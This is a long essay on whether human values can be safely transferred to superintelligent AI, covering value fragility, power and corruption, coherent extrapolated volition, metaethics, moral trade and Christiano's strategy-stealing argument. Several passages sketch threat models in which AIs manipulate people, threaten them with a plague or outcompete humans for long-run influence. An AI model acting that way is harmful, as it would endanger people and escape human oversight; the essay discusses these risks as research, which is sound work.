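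Dai thinks even a well-meaning AI could push people into this territory. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them options that some part of them can't resist, like much stronger versions of video games and social media. In looking for what someone likes most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to her values. If she asked it for moral advice, it could sincerely give her an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. Other people's AIs could do all this on purpose. Manipulation is easier to learn than defence, because a manipulator can check whether the target now behaves as desired, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information.

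People have some protection because they can notice that a situation is strange and stop to think. Careful reasoning has served humanity fairly well far outside the conditions humans evolved in. But instinct and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, and often are when somebody badly wants a conclusion to be true. When the two disagree, the person knows that she is confused, but she can't work out what to do from that alone.

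Dai argues that a person's nearly random reaction to a situation far beyond her experience is a poor guide to what she really values, and that an AI shouldn't try to maximise it. One could object that values can't give wrong answers, because if they are just whatever a person values, there is nothing else for them to match. But Dai's argument requires only that some of a person's reactions have a better claim than others to be her values, which doesn't depend on any objective moral truth.

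Few people would stop to think about such questions, according to *Wei Dai's Shortform*. Dai believes the vast majority don't care about working out what is right by careful philosophical reasoning and are playing status games instead. If so, transferring values to a powerful AI raises another problem, because some of those values may depend on needing other people's approval. Suppose the baker sends bread to the shelter partly because her neighbours think well of people who do. Her emulation may have no neighbours, or may be so powerful that it no longer needs their good opinion, and nobody can say in advance how much of her generosity would remain.

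Evolution gives another reason to distrust ordinary values. Dale and Saad examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. For example, people may favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors survive, and they would feel the same loyalty whether or not it was justified. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it. That seems too strong if the alternative is an AI with no concern for people. But an AI that faithfully served an inherited prejudice would spread its effects further than ever before.

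### Are people paperclippers to each other?

Yudkowsky has long argued, much as MacAskill does, that value is fragile. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. The page presents this as a thought experiment rather than a plausible outcome.

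The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks what happens if we apply this reasoning to people. He thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two ways of scoring options can agree closely over a limited range. But an agent that searches a vastly larger range for the highest score on one may find an option where the two no longer agree, and that option's score on the other could be anything.

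Suppose the baker and her sister both want people to be happy. They have never noticed that the baker counts all happiness equally, while her sister counts only happiness that comes from something real.

| Option | Happiness | Share that is real | Baker's score | Sister's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sack the oldest employee | −20 | 100% | −20 | −20 |
| Give yesterday's bread to the shelter | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
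| Hold a film night for the street | 20 | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Pay for a new hospital wing | 500 | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| Fill a galaxy with thriving towns | 1,000,000 | 98% | 1,000,000 | 980,000 |
| Fill a galaxy with people in experience machines | 50,000,000 | 0% | 50,000,000 | 0 |

The sisters rank the first five options identically and give them nearly the same scores. Someone could watch them run the shop together for 40 years and never see them disagree. But an AI that maximises the baker's score will choose the last option, which her sister considers worthless, while one that maximises her sister's score will choose the towns, which the baker scores at only 2% of the last option. Engineers who tried to learn the baker's values from her behaviour might well end up with her sister's, since the data fit both.

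In debates about AI risk, a paperclipper is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, and the term now also covers any agent whose ideal future is worthless by your standards. Carlsmith asks whether most humans are paperclippers relative to one another. Some of his friends would be content with experience machines, or with one perfect experience repeated endlessly, and Yudkowsky gives both as examples of how to lose nearly all value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share several stops, then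 split and run to opposite ends of the map.

In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith suggests that someone who takes the argument seriously enough should worry even about a superintelligent version of their best friend or their mother. His essay goes further. People change when they read a book or fall in love, so the same logic would lead you to distrust yourself next week and conclude that only you, exactly as you are now, could safely rule the universe. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says the premises are questionable in many ways. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips. But he wants those who apply the argument to machines to explain why it doesn't also apply to humans. They could reply that people's values converge on reflection, which he calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

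Some small differences in values do less damage than the sisters' did. Suppose instead that both sisters care about health and friendship, and a galaxy has room for 1,000 units of the two combined. The baker gives each unit of health 1.1 points and each unit of friendship 0.9, and her sister does the reverse. If the baker fills the galaxy with health, her sister scores it at 900 out of a possible 1,100. She loses 18%, even though the baker ignored friendship completely. A small difference ruins the outcome when one person considers something essential and the other is willing to do without it. Both do fairly well when they only weigh the same goods a little differently and more of one can make up for less of the other.

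Carlsmith says that the argument needs a better account of when the agreement breaks down. He also cites an objection by the researcher Katja Grace. Human faces could be called fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but machine-learning systems that generate faces hardly ever leave off the nose. Likewise, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* says that people "invisibly share an enormous reef of values", which is why we rarely notice how many ways an innocent wish could go wrong. People may therefore differ mostly in the harmless way. But the evidence for this comes almost entirely from choices among ordinary options, and the sisters would have supplied the same evidence.

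### Why it might go well anyway

Wyeth isn't very worried about losing, say, 10% or 20% of the attainable value. He is trying to stop AI from killing everyone, doesn't believe in "correct" values, and says that most of his preferences have diminishing returns, so each extra amount of something matters less to him than the last. This helps a lot if it is true of people in general. Suppose the baker's score stops rising at 1,000,000. The towns would then satisfy her as fully as the experience machines do, and even a slight wish to please her sister would decide which she chooses.

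*3. Uploading* doubts that this would restrain dictators. You could give each of them a virtual palace with virtual servants, but they also want security, admiration and the power to make others live as they think right. They rarely give up power once they live comfortably. Some of these wants can't be satisfied for everyone at once. For example, only one person can be the most admired.

Another problem with relying on diminishing returns is that if one planet's resources satisfy most of a person's wants, the remaining wants will determine what happens to the rest of the galaxy. Those wants could be generous, and Carlsmith mentions the hope that selfish wants will be satisfied first, leaving impartial concern for others to guide the person's choices. But they could also include a mild conviction that sinners deserve punishment, which did little harm while the person was preoccupied with money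 and family.

Another source of hope is that people don't try to optimise everything. Carlsmith points out that if your neighbour has a hobby you consider a waste of time, you don't go into his garden and rearrange it, because the garden is his. You would step in if he were torturing someone there, but otherwise people deal with many differences in values by dividing things up and leaving each other alone. A faithful copy would inherit this habit. If the sisters each took half the galaxy, the baker would get 51% of her best possible score and her sister 50% of hers, which is far better for each of them than the other's ideal.

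Whether a person would keep leaving others alone after gaining far more power depends on why they do so now. A utilitarian has no basic reason to leave a neighbour's garden alone if rearranging its atoms could produce more happiness. She may respect it now because interfering would cause trouble, but she wouldn't face much trouble if she had no serious rivals. So a thoughtful person with a consistent theory of the good could be more dangerous to copy into an AI than someone who has never had a theory and just thinks it rude to interfere.

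A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that agents with other values are such a threat. If other people's values really are as bad from your point of view as a paperclip maximizer's, every birth adds another agent with the wrong values and reduces your share of power. Yet living among 800 million people doesn't seem better for you, even selfishly, than living among 8 billion. The commenter concludes that an argument that makes ordinary population growth a danger is probably flawed. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves. But newborns don't gain the vast power that this section is about, and the commenter accepts that warlike AIs, or AIs that formed a coalition against humans, could be much worse.

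Some people in AI safety are more confident, at least about themselves. They expect that if they uploaded themselves, cautiously increased their intelligence and took plenty of time to reflect, the future would probably be very good. They have several reasons. Anyone who receives such power could easily have been one of the people who didn't, which gives them a reason to share it. People's instincts about fairness may grow into a wider concern for others. Much of the harm people do comes from scarcity, which would end. And people who hold money or authority for a community often feel bound to use it for the community's purposes, even when their own preferences differ.

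Growing slowly also addresses Dai's worry, since a person who takes small steps has time to test her values before she relies on them. But a powerful emulation would have to make very many choices, and it would use its own judgement to decide which steps were small. Dai finds uploading carefully chosen people "somewhat ok", but partly because power corrupts, he considers it much scarier than his preferred plan of pausing AI until philosophers understand how to answer such questions.

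### Does power corrupt?

*3. Uploading* relies on the same saying and supports it by observing that very few autocrats have served their citizens well. It admits that autocrats may be a biased sample. Ruthless people may be more likely to seek power and to get it, in which case power needn't have changed them. For value transfer, choosing the original carefully would solve much of the problem if bad rulers were bad from the start, but even a kind original might not be enough if power makes people worse.

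The best-known experiment on whether power corrupts people is weak evidence that it does. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and some of the guards became abusive. The historian Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards to be harsh. In a British mock-prison study by Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

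Other psychologists tried to make people feel powerful for a few minutes. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled having power over somebody were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. They were more likely to draw an E on their own foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to others. Ten years later, Many Labs 3 retested the effect of power on perspective-taking at about 20 sites and didn't find it. Another study, of 42 people, reported that standing in an expansive pose changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried it with 200 people, the participants felt more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks didn't change.

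Experiments that give people real control over money are more relevant. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom in setting pay more often enriched themselves at a cost to the group as a whole. Honest people started out behaving better, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. More encouragingly, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power increased selfishness mainly among people for whom being moral was not important to their identity.

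Power probably does make some people behave worse, though the evidence is much weaker than the saying suggests. All of these experiments involved small stakes, and the participants knew they would soon go home as ordinary people. An emulation that controlled a galaxy would be in a very different position, and it would have inherited any tendency its original had to change under power, even one she never had occasion to discover. A downloaded AI might avoid this, since engineers could try to copy what the baker cares about without copying how she responds to flattery or to getting away with things, but they would then have to find out how the AI itself responds.

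## Do people's values converge on reflection, or does the starting point decide?

Engineers could give an AI the values a person would hold if she knew more and had thought for longer, rather than the values she holds on the day of the transfer. If the baker is wrong about animals or strangers by her own standards, an AI that followed her improved values wouldn't spread the mistake across a galaxy. If everyone's improved values turned out to be the same, it would hardly matter whose values the engineers started from. Otherwise, the choice of person would still decide the future, and the method of improvement might too.

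### Humans who serve ants

We have trouble seeing what our own values leave out because we can examine them only with our own concepts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer works around this problem with short memoirs by imagined humans who serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve us.

In one memoir, the humans want exactly what the ants want. They build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because ants have no concept of infection and so the humans never studied it. In another, the humans have identified the disease as a fungus but are only allowed to act in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Humans who are only allowed to give advice do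 no better, because they can't explain the fungus to the ants.

Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. Humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies. Humans who may do anything except alter the sacred Ant Hill fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth. The ants don't know what a planet is, but they might have liked to live on those planets too, even in slightly different hills, and the humans can't offer them that.

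Conitzer assumes that the ants stay as they are, and he leaves emulation and enhanced brains out of his argument. This matters for the choice between uploading and downloading, because an uploaded baker could learn what a fungus is and change her mind about what to do, whereas a downloaded list of her present wishes would leave her in the position of the ants. AI may also never be as far above us as we are above ants, or people might be able to follow its reasoning with enough help. Conitzer doubts that we can count on this, since physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

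In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if the ants understood everything that humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure that the Council's question means anything, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain instead, it would be acting mainly on its own opinion of what is good for ants.

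### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the best-known plan for answering the Council's question on behalf of humans. It starts with a much easier case, in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

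An AI could extend this to harder questions. It would start with a detailed model of Fred's mind, predict how certain improvements would change him, and work out what the improved Fred would want. It would do the same for everyone alive today and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky describes the improvements and the ways of combining the results in a sentence that he calls poetic and then explains clause by clause.

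| Clause | What the AI has to work out |
|---|---|
| Knew more | What Fred would choose if he had the facts |
| Thought faster | What he would choose after more thought, or with a more powerful brain |
| Were more the people we wished we were | What he would want without the traits he would like to be rid of |
| Had grown up farther together | What he would want after years of living and arguing with other people, instead of deciding alone in a padded cell |
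| Converges rather than diverges | Where humanity's course is predictable, and where it depends on decisions that people haven't made yet |
| Cohere rather than interfere | Whether different people's wishes support or oppose one another |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Which of his own desires Fred would want the AI to count |
| Interpreted as we wish | Whether people would want to rewrite the procedure or replace it |

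The clause about who we wish we were lets the AI set aside some of a person's cruelty without appealing to anyone else's morality. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. But this works only because Fred disapproves of his own hatred, and someone who was proud of their hatred might keep it.

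Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction like this. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the correction about the diamond at once, but the correction about Steve might seem obvious to him only after years of education and argument. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, for example because Fred's life could go in several directions. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if you brought one and complain if you didn't.

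### When the improved wishes disagree

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. His proposal also requires less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

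Where the outcome depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". The procedure can therefore avoid doing harm when values don't converge, but a shutdown doesn't produce a good future. It leaves people where they were before, along with any other AIs that somebody has built in the meantime.

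LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge among the plan's main problems. It also says that Yudkowsky considered the plan obsolete almost as soon as he published it. In the essay itself, he withdrew only his rules for weighing agreement, demoting them to a sketch of a pleasant world to live in. Two days after writing the essay, he worried that these rules would make it too hard to escape the programmers' original design, because people who have to compromise on everything must also compromise on whether to stop compromising. He kept the idea that the AI should begin by working out what people would want somebody to build, even if the answer turned out to be something completely different.

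Yudkowsky didn't promise that everyone would arrive at the same morality. He thought a grand unifying theory quite unlikely, and expected people to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He also allowed that different starting designs might lead to different end states, each the best by its own standard. His response was "okay. Whatever", provided people ended up somewhere nice to live. That attitude is reasonable if the aim is to avoid catastrophe, but it matters a great deal which end state people reach if the aim is a near-best future.

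One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments shows why people with opposed values might still accept the plan. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to build a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist in their position, and decide to follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would choose to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, because they'd expect everybody who reflected for long enough to see the truth of Islam. He would choose the same procedure but expect a different result. Each side can agree to it as long as it expects to be vindicated, though at least one will be disappointed. Their agreement would help to prevent a fight, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether their values converge.

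Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answer only yes or no. But moral improvement can look like disaster to people from an earlier time. In 1800, even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and a judge chosen from among them might have vetoed the year 2000. A judge who always trusted the AI, however, would be useless if it had made a mistake.

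### Choosing which better self to trust

Carlsmith has examined what he calls idealising subjectivism, the philosophical view behind plans like this one. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the facts. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on us could agree that her idealised self would favour what is good, but would say she would favour it because it was already good.

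The view is attractive because it lets people be wrong about their values without assuming that there is a moral truth. In an easy case, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but would stop caring if he found out that it was a robot with no feelings. Like Fred, he has made a mistake about the world. A harder case is a man who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows that the money could save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. He isn't missing any fact, so anyone who prefers that choice has to judge that vivid imagination improves a decision rather than distorting it.

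This problem wouldn't arise for an AI with "maximise paperclips" written into a slot in its program. Engineers could make it cleverer and better informed, then check that the slot was unchanged. People have no such slot, and on this view a person's values are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can test the process by checking whether it preserved her values.

Suppose a novel contains no false statements but reliably turns altruists into egoists. The baker would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards, so what she ideally values depends on whether her ideal self has read it. One possible sign of brainwashing is that the method would have worked with any message, as with an orator who could convince you of anything. But people also grow attached to whichever town they were born in, and few regard that as brainwashing. And the novel wouldn't show this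 sign if it works only because of what it says.

Requiring a person's ideal self to know everything doesn't help much, because nobody with a human brain could. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light about in complicated patterns. This version can't explain why to the original, except to say that it's a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, and probably not conscious. The original would rather have puppies playing in the grass, which the enlarged version says would be a ridiculous mistake. The enlarged version may have discovered something precious, or he may have become something like an AI that only wants to make paperclips, even though he started out as Carlsmith.

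It is unclear what could determine the right process of reflection. A rule that ignores the baker's own attitudes will seem arbitrary if it does more than correct her factual mistakes. Her present attitudes to reflection may be vague, or may themselves need improving. And we can't find out which process her ideal self would choose without already knowing which process produces that self.

Requiring that people endorse the process that shaped their values doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone whose process includes the novel becomes an egoist and is glad to have read it, while someone whose process leaves it out becomes an altruist and is glad to have avoided it. Both endorse the process they went through, and nothing within either process shows which is right. Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated has the same problem, because the programmers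 have to supply a first version of the process before anyone's improved wishes can revise it.

Another possibility is to let the baker, as she is now, choose among her ideal selves. This gives an answer, but it leaves the decision to the person whose judgement was in doubt. Carlsmith's position is close to this one. He thinks people can give hypothetical versions of themselves more or less authority, as they might with advisers, but can't avoid deciding for themselves what to value. Deferring to an ideal self is riskier for people who are already sure of their values. Someone with no firm views has little to lose, but someone who would die for her convictions may be giving them up for the result of a partly arbitrary procedure.

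### What depends on metaethics

Some of this disagreement comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, Dai described two positions for people who don't believe there are facts about what everyone should value. One is that there are still facts about the right way to turn a person's emotions, vague intuitions and circular preferences into well-defined preferences. The other is that there are no such facts, and a person can only think about what she wants until she makes up her mind.

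The two positions lead to opposite advice about uploading. If there is a right way to turn the baker's jumble of feelings into clear preferences, engineers could find it and build an AI that serves her perfectly without being a copy of her. A copy might even be worse, because the baker may have neither the talent nor the patience for the philosophy. If there is no right way, the only method left is to run a copy of the baker and let it think.

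Wyeth thinks the second position is basically right. He adds that even one person might reach different values on reflection, probably depending on their surroundings. If two copies of the baker could reflect for a thousand years and come to different conclusions because they had different neighbours, there is even less reason to expect eight billion people to agree.

Dai asked whether it was acceptable to base a safety plan on a metaethical assumption when philosophers disagree so widely and are unlikely to settle the matter in time. Wyeth replied that his plan didn't depend on one. If there is a correct way for people to complete their values, some of the emulations might discover it, or build an AI that could, and they would have plenty of time once the immediate danger had passed. If nobody can ever discover it, every plan is hopeless. This is a good defence of a plan for preventing extinction.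 But to reach a near-best future, the emulations who found the answer would also need the power to act on it, or an audience willing to listen.

Moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, would offer a better reason to expect convergence. People who reflected carefully might come to agree, as astronomers do, because they were studying the same facts. Conitzer suggests that a realist can feel more comfortable about leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI, since it is more likely than we are to work out what is right. But the AI would also have to care about doing what is right, and we might dislike the answer. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity slowly die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

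Even if there are moral facts, our reflection may not lead us to them. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave them a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to our moral beliefs, with natural selection in place of the pill.

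If evolution distorted the values we start with, thinking harder about them may make them more consistent without correcting the distortion. In the most ambitious form of this argument, our values are deeply mistaken and we know of no way to get from them to better ones. Telling the AI to do whatever true morality requires wouldn't solve this, because the decision to give that instruction would rest on the same suspect values. Dale and Saad don't endorse this version, and they consider arguments against all values at once arguably the least plausible kind. Narrower arguments, such as those against favouring our own species, are harder to dismiss.

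People who think morality depends on our attitudes also have to deal with evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose the right thing is whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information, and a baker believes it is always wrong to waste food. If people would drop the feeling behind her belief after learning where it came from, then the facts about evolution are evidence against the belief. So anyone who wants to extrapolate the baker's values must predict, or decide, how she would respond to debunking arguments after such reflection, and experts disagree about how people ought to respond to them.

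An AI that revised its values in response to such arguments could also influence its final values by choosing which arguments to look for. Dale and Saad warn that it might respond acceptably to each argument and still go wrong over a series of them. They would rather have an AI that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much, because a mistaken change in a powerful AI could be catastrophic, while people might still correct an AI that had been too cautious.

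Yudkowsky points to moral progress over the past few thousand years as evidence that reflection brings people's values closer together. The widespread rejection of slavery is an impressive example. But the societies that came to reject slavery traded with one another, read one another's books and sometimes fought over it, so we can't tell whether they would have reached the same view if they had reflected separately. We also can't tell how far people who agree about slavery would agree about how to use a galaxy.

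### How narrow is the target?

Whether people's values converge matters much only if the futures they might choose differ widely in value. MacAskill argues that they do in *Better Futures*, the 2025 series from the research organisation Forethought. He treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. Suppose, for illustration, that we have an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the attainable value, which gives an expected value of 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise this by 2 percentage points, to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, with the same risk of extinction, would raise it by 72 points, to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

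A future in which humanity survives and prospers might still achieve as little as 10% of the value it could have. Even in what most people today would call a utopia, with peace, freedom and plenty for everyone, the inhabitants might be wrong about whether digital minds can suffer, how to treat animals, how many people there should be, what makes a life go well, or what to do with distant stars. If the value of the future is the product of five such factors, and the inhabitants score 80% on each, they achieve 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the attainable value. To achieve 90%, they would need to score almost 98% on every factor.

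Whether multiplication is right depends on the factors. If a civilisation uses half the available stars and gets half as much good out of each as it could, it achieves a quarter of the possible total, at least for somebody who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as good. But multiplying would exaggerate the loss for goods that partly make up for each other, as health and friendship do. If the 80% is the chance of answering each question correctly, and one wrong answer ruins everything, the chance of getting all five right is 33% when the mistakes are independent, but 80% when each civilisation gets either all five right or all five wrong.

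MacAskill argues that many views on which goodness has a ceiling are hard to satisfy, even though the ceiling might seem easy to reach. For example, if good things stop adding value beyond some point but bad things keep subtracting it, a small proportion of terrible places in a very large civilisation could cancel out much of the good.

Another objection is that measuring futures as a share of the best possible one makes almost anything look poor. A future a third as good as an astronomically good one could be more wonderful than anything humans have known, so it seems odd to call it a failure. This is a fair complaint about the word "failure" and a good reason to keep the standards separate, but it doesn't make the highest standard easier to meet.

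### Trading instead of agreeing

Agreement would lead people to aim at this target only if it were widespread and accurate, and if they were motivated to act on it. MacAskill doubts that all three conditions will be met. A society can agree on something false, and someone can accept that a moral view is correct without wanting to give up her own plans for it.

He is more hopeful about a combination of partial agreement and trade. In a moral trade, people with different values each give up what matters less to them in return for what matters more, without having to persuade each other. Suppose the baker wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with thriving towns, while a conservationist wants nearby galaxies left untouched and doesn't care about the others. They share 1,000 galaxies, of which 10 are nearby. If they split the nearby and distant galaxies equally, both get 50% of what they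 want. If the conservationist takes all the nearby galaxies and the baker takes the rest, the conservationist gets 100% and the baker 99%.

Trade works less well between people who want the same resources for incompatible purposes. The baker and her sister, who disagree about experience machines, can do little better than divide the galaxies between them. If only 1% of the people with power aim at what is really best, and everyone else also wants every galaxy, the 1% may end up with about 1% of the galaxies. Trade can't help at all if nobody aims at what is best, because nobody would bargain for it.

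Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who knows that the baker hates suffering could threaten to create some unless she gives him what he wants. If she refused and he carried out the threat to protect his reputation, the harm might outweigh the gains from many honest bargains. How groups should vote or bargain is a separate problem, but no bargaining rule will do much good if some parties gain by threatening to do what the others most fear.

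### What companies train AI to do

All these plans require somebody to try to give an AI idealised values, but AI companies mostly train their systems to meet task preferences, which means doing what users ask in the way users like. A company can easily pay people to write sample poems or pick the better of two answers, but it would struggle to collect good examples of making a society just, or to score attempts at it. Customers also pay for finished work rather than for moral improvement.

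An AI trained in this way can be honest, helpful and safe without making the future much better. It may know a lot about ethics, but it will apply that knowledge only to the tasks somebody gives it. If a company asks for a plan to make another planet habitable, the AI might produce an excellent one that the company doesn't object to, even though it would spread the suffering of wild animals to a place where there had been none.

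OpenAI's experiment with rewarding honesty, fairness and openness to correction shows that companies can train for more than task performance. But an assistant can have those traits without having any view about how a galaxy's resources should be used. In 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed something more ambitious. Researchers would record groups of people deliberating about moral questions, train a language model on the records, and use it to simulate deliberation about new questions. This proposal resembles Yudkowsky's plan but is more modest and practical. The simulated groups would probably reason best about questions similar to those the real groups had discussed.

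Even a company that built an AI with idealised values might have trouble keeping it switched on. If an AI had told a medieval ruler that he would accept homosexuality on reflection, he would probably have concluded that the AI was broken. A modern customer might react the same way to the views she would hold on reflection. The AI could try to persuade her, but that would again raise Dai's worry about moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

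## Can good values survive competition?

Suppose the baker's values are good and engineers transfer them to an AI perfectly. If her AI has rivals, they will hold other people's values, or values that no person holds. If some of those values make an AI better at gaining power, the baker's values could lose a little influence each year, even if her AI always does what she would want.

### Copying a rival's strategy

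Power is useful for almost any purpose, so an AI with good aims has as much reason to gather it as one with bad aims. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. The 100 competitors are then evenly matched and should finish with equal shares, so humans would keep 99% between them. (Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.)

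The argument works only if Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds, where "stealing" means copying. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later what to do with the influence, which they need because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

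If a ruthless bakery chain buys flour mills because flour is about to become expensive, the baker's AI can buy mills too. The baker keeps the profits from her mills, and she can wait until the competition is over before spending any on the shelter. Some strategies are harder to copy. Anyone can prefer to do business with people who share their values, but this helps a majority more than a minority. A parliament might also have obscure rules that favour one side, and the other side could compete only by changing them.

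Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might not manage to align AI at all. A perfect value transfer would rule that out, but the other ten could still happen.

| Possible failure | How a rival could pull ahead | How much it worries Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Change between generations | Later generations want different things | The main failure in the past, but he worries about it much less than about AI |
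| Institutions | Organisations with some kinds of aims work better than others | A real problem, but a smaller one than AI alignment |
| Fragile bodies | An AI that doesn't need people can threaten them with a plague | People could go into storage for later revival, though he doubts they will have to |
| Fragile minds | Manipulating a person changes what her AI does | Possibly worse, because people would hate to stop talking to each other |
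| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideologies win converts more easily than subtle values | More than the two kinds of fragility |
| Bargaining | A group with 1% of the power threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Unsure, but it could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some agents take risks with the world that others refuse to take | Probably not a big deal |
| Unity | AIs with simple, explicit values find it easier to work together | Probably not a big problem, since people can share gains or draw lots for them |
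| Simulations | Part of our influence may come through simulated civilisations | Little, since he sees no obvious way for it to favour one side |
| Other wants | An AI spends everything on influence while people also want to enjoy life | Probably small, but he isn't confident |

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough for people to act as if it were and then look for exceptions. He also thinks it matters in practice that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. Someone else could conclude from the same ten rows that the assumption is false. The important questions are how large the exceptions are and whether they add up over time.

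Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments on Christiano's post. People make mistakes, and an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival that makes none. Some winning strategies may also be too complicated for the user to understand, so an AI that needs her approval can't copy them. Christiano replied that the AI would understand that its user wants to make money and stay in control of it, and that he didn't have narrow wishes in mind, such as starting a car company. Dai thought these preferences were much broader than the ones in Christiano's earlier proposals for safe AI, and suspected him of using narrow preferences to argue for safety and broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said he had always meant what the user would want on reflection.

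An AI that has fully taken on the baker's values avoids this problem, because it can make a clever move without waiting for her to understand it. But she would then have to trust many moves she couldn't check.

### When a rival won't make a deal

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith sets technical alignment aside and asks what could still go wrong. He thinks people conflate several problems.

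Once technology is good enough, almost any job will go to something cheaper and better than a biological human. Carlsmith thinks this is close to certain, but human values could still survive. If the baker hires a guard to watch her children at night, the guard does the work, but her love for them guides it. An AI could similarly take over all the work while the baker's values still guided it. People might also lose control of the institutions that are supposed to serve them, but that is a separate problem.

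Building an AI to pursue good aims may also take more resources than building one to pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. Researchers call this kind of disadvantage an alignment tax, and better engineering could reduce it. But some disadvantages come from the values themselves. If the baker refuses to lie to suppliers, an AI with a perfect copy of her values will refuse too, and engineers can't remove that disadvantage without changing the values.

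Other contests leave every competitor worse off. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, or several groups may burn most of their fuel racing to settle the galaxy first. All of them would prefer a slower race, so a reliable agreement would help everyone. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful here because better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

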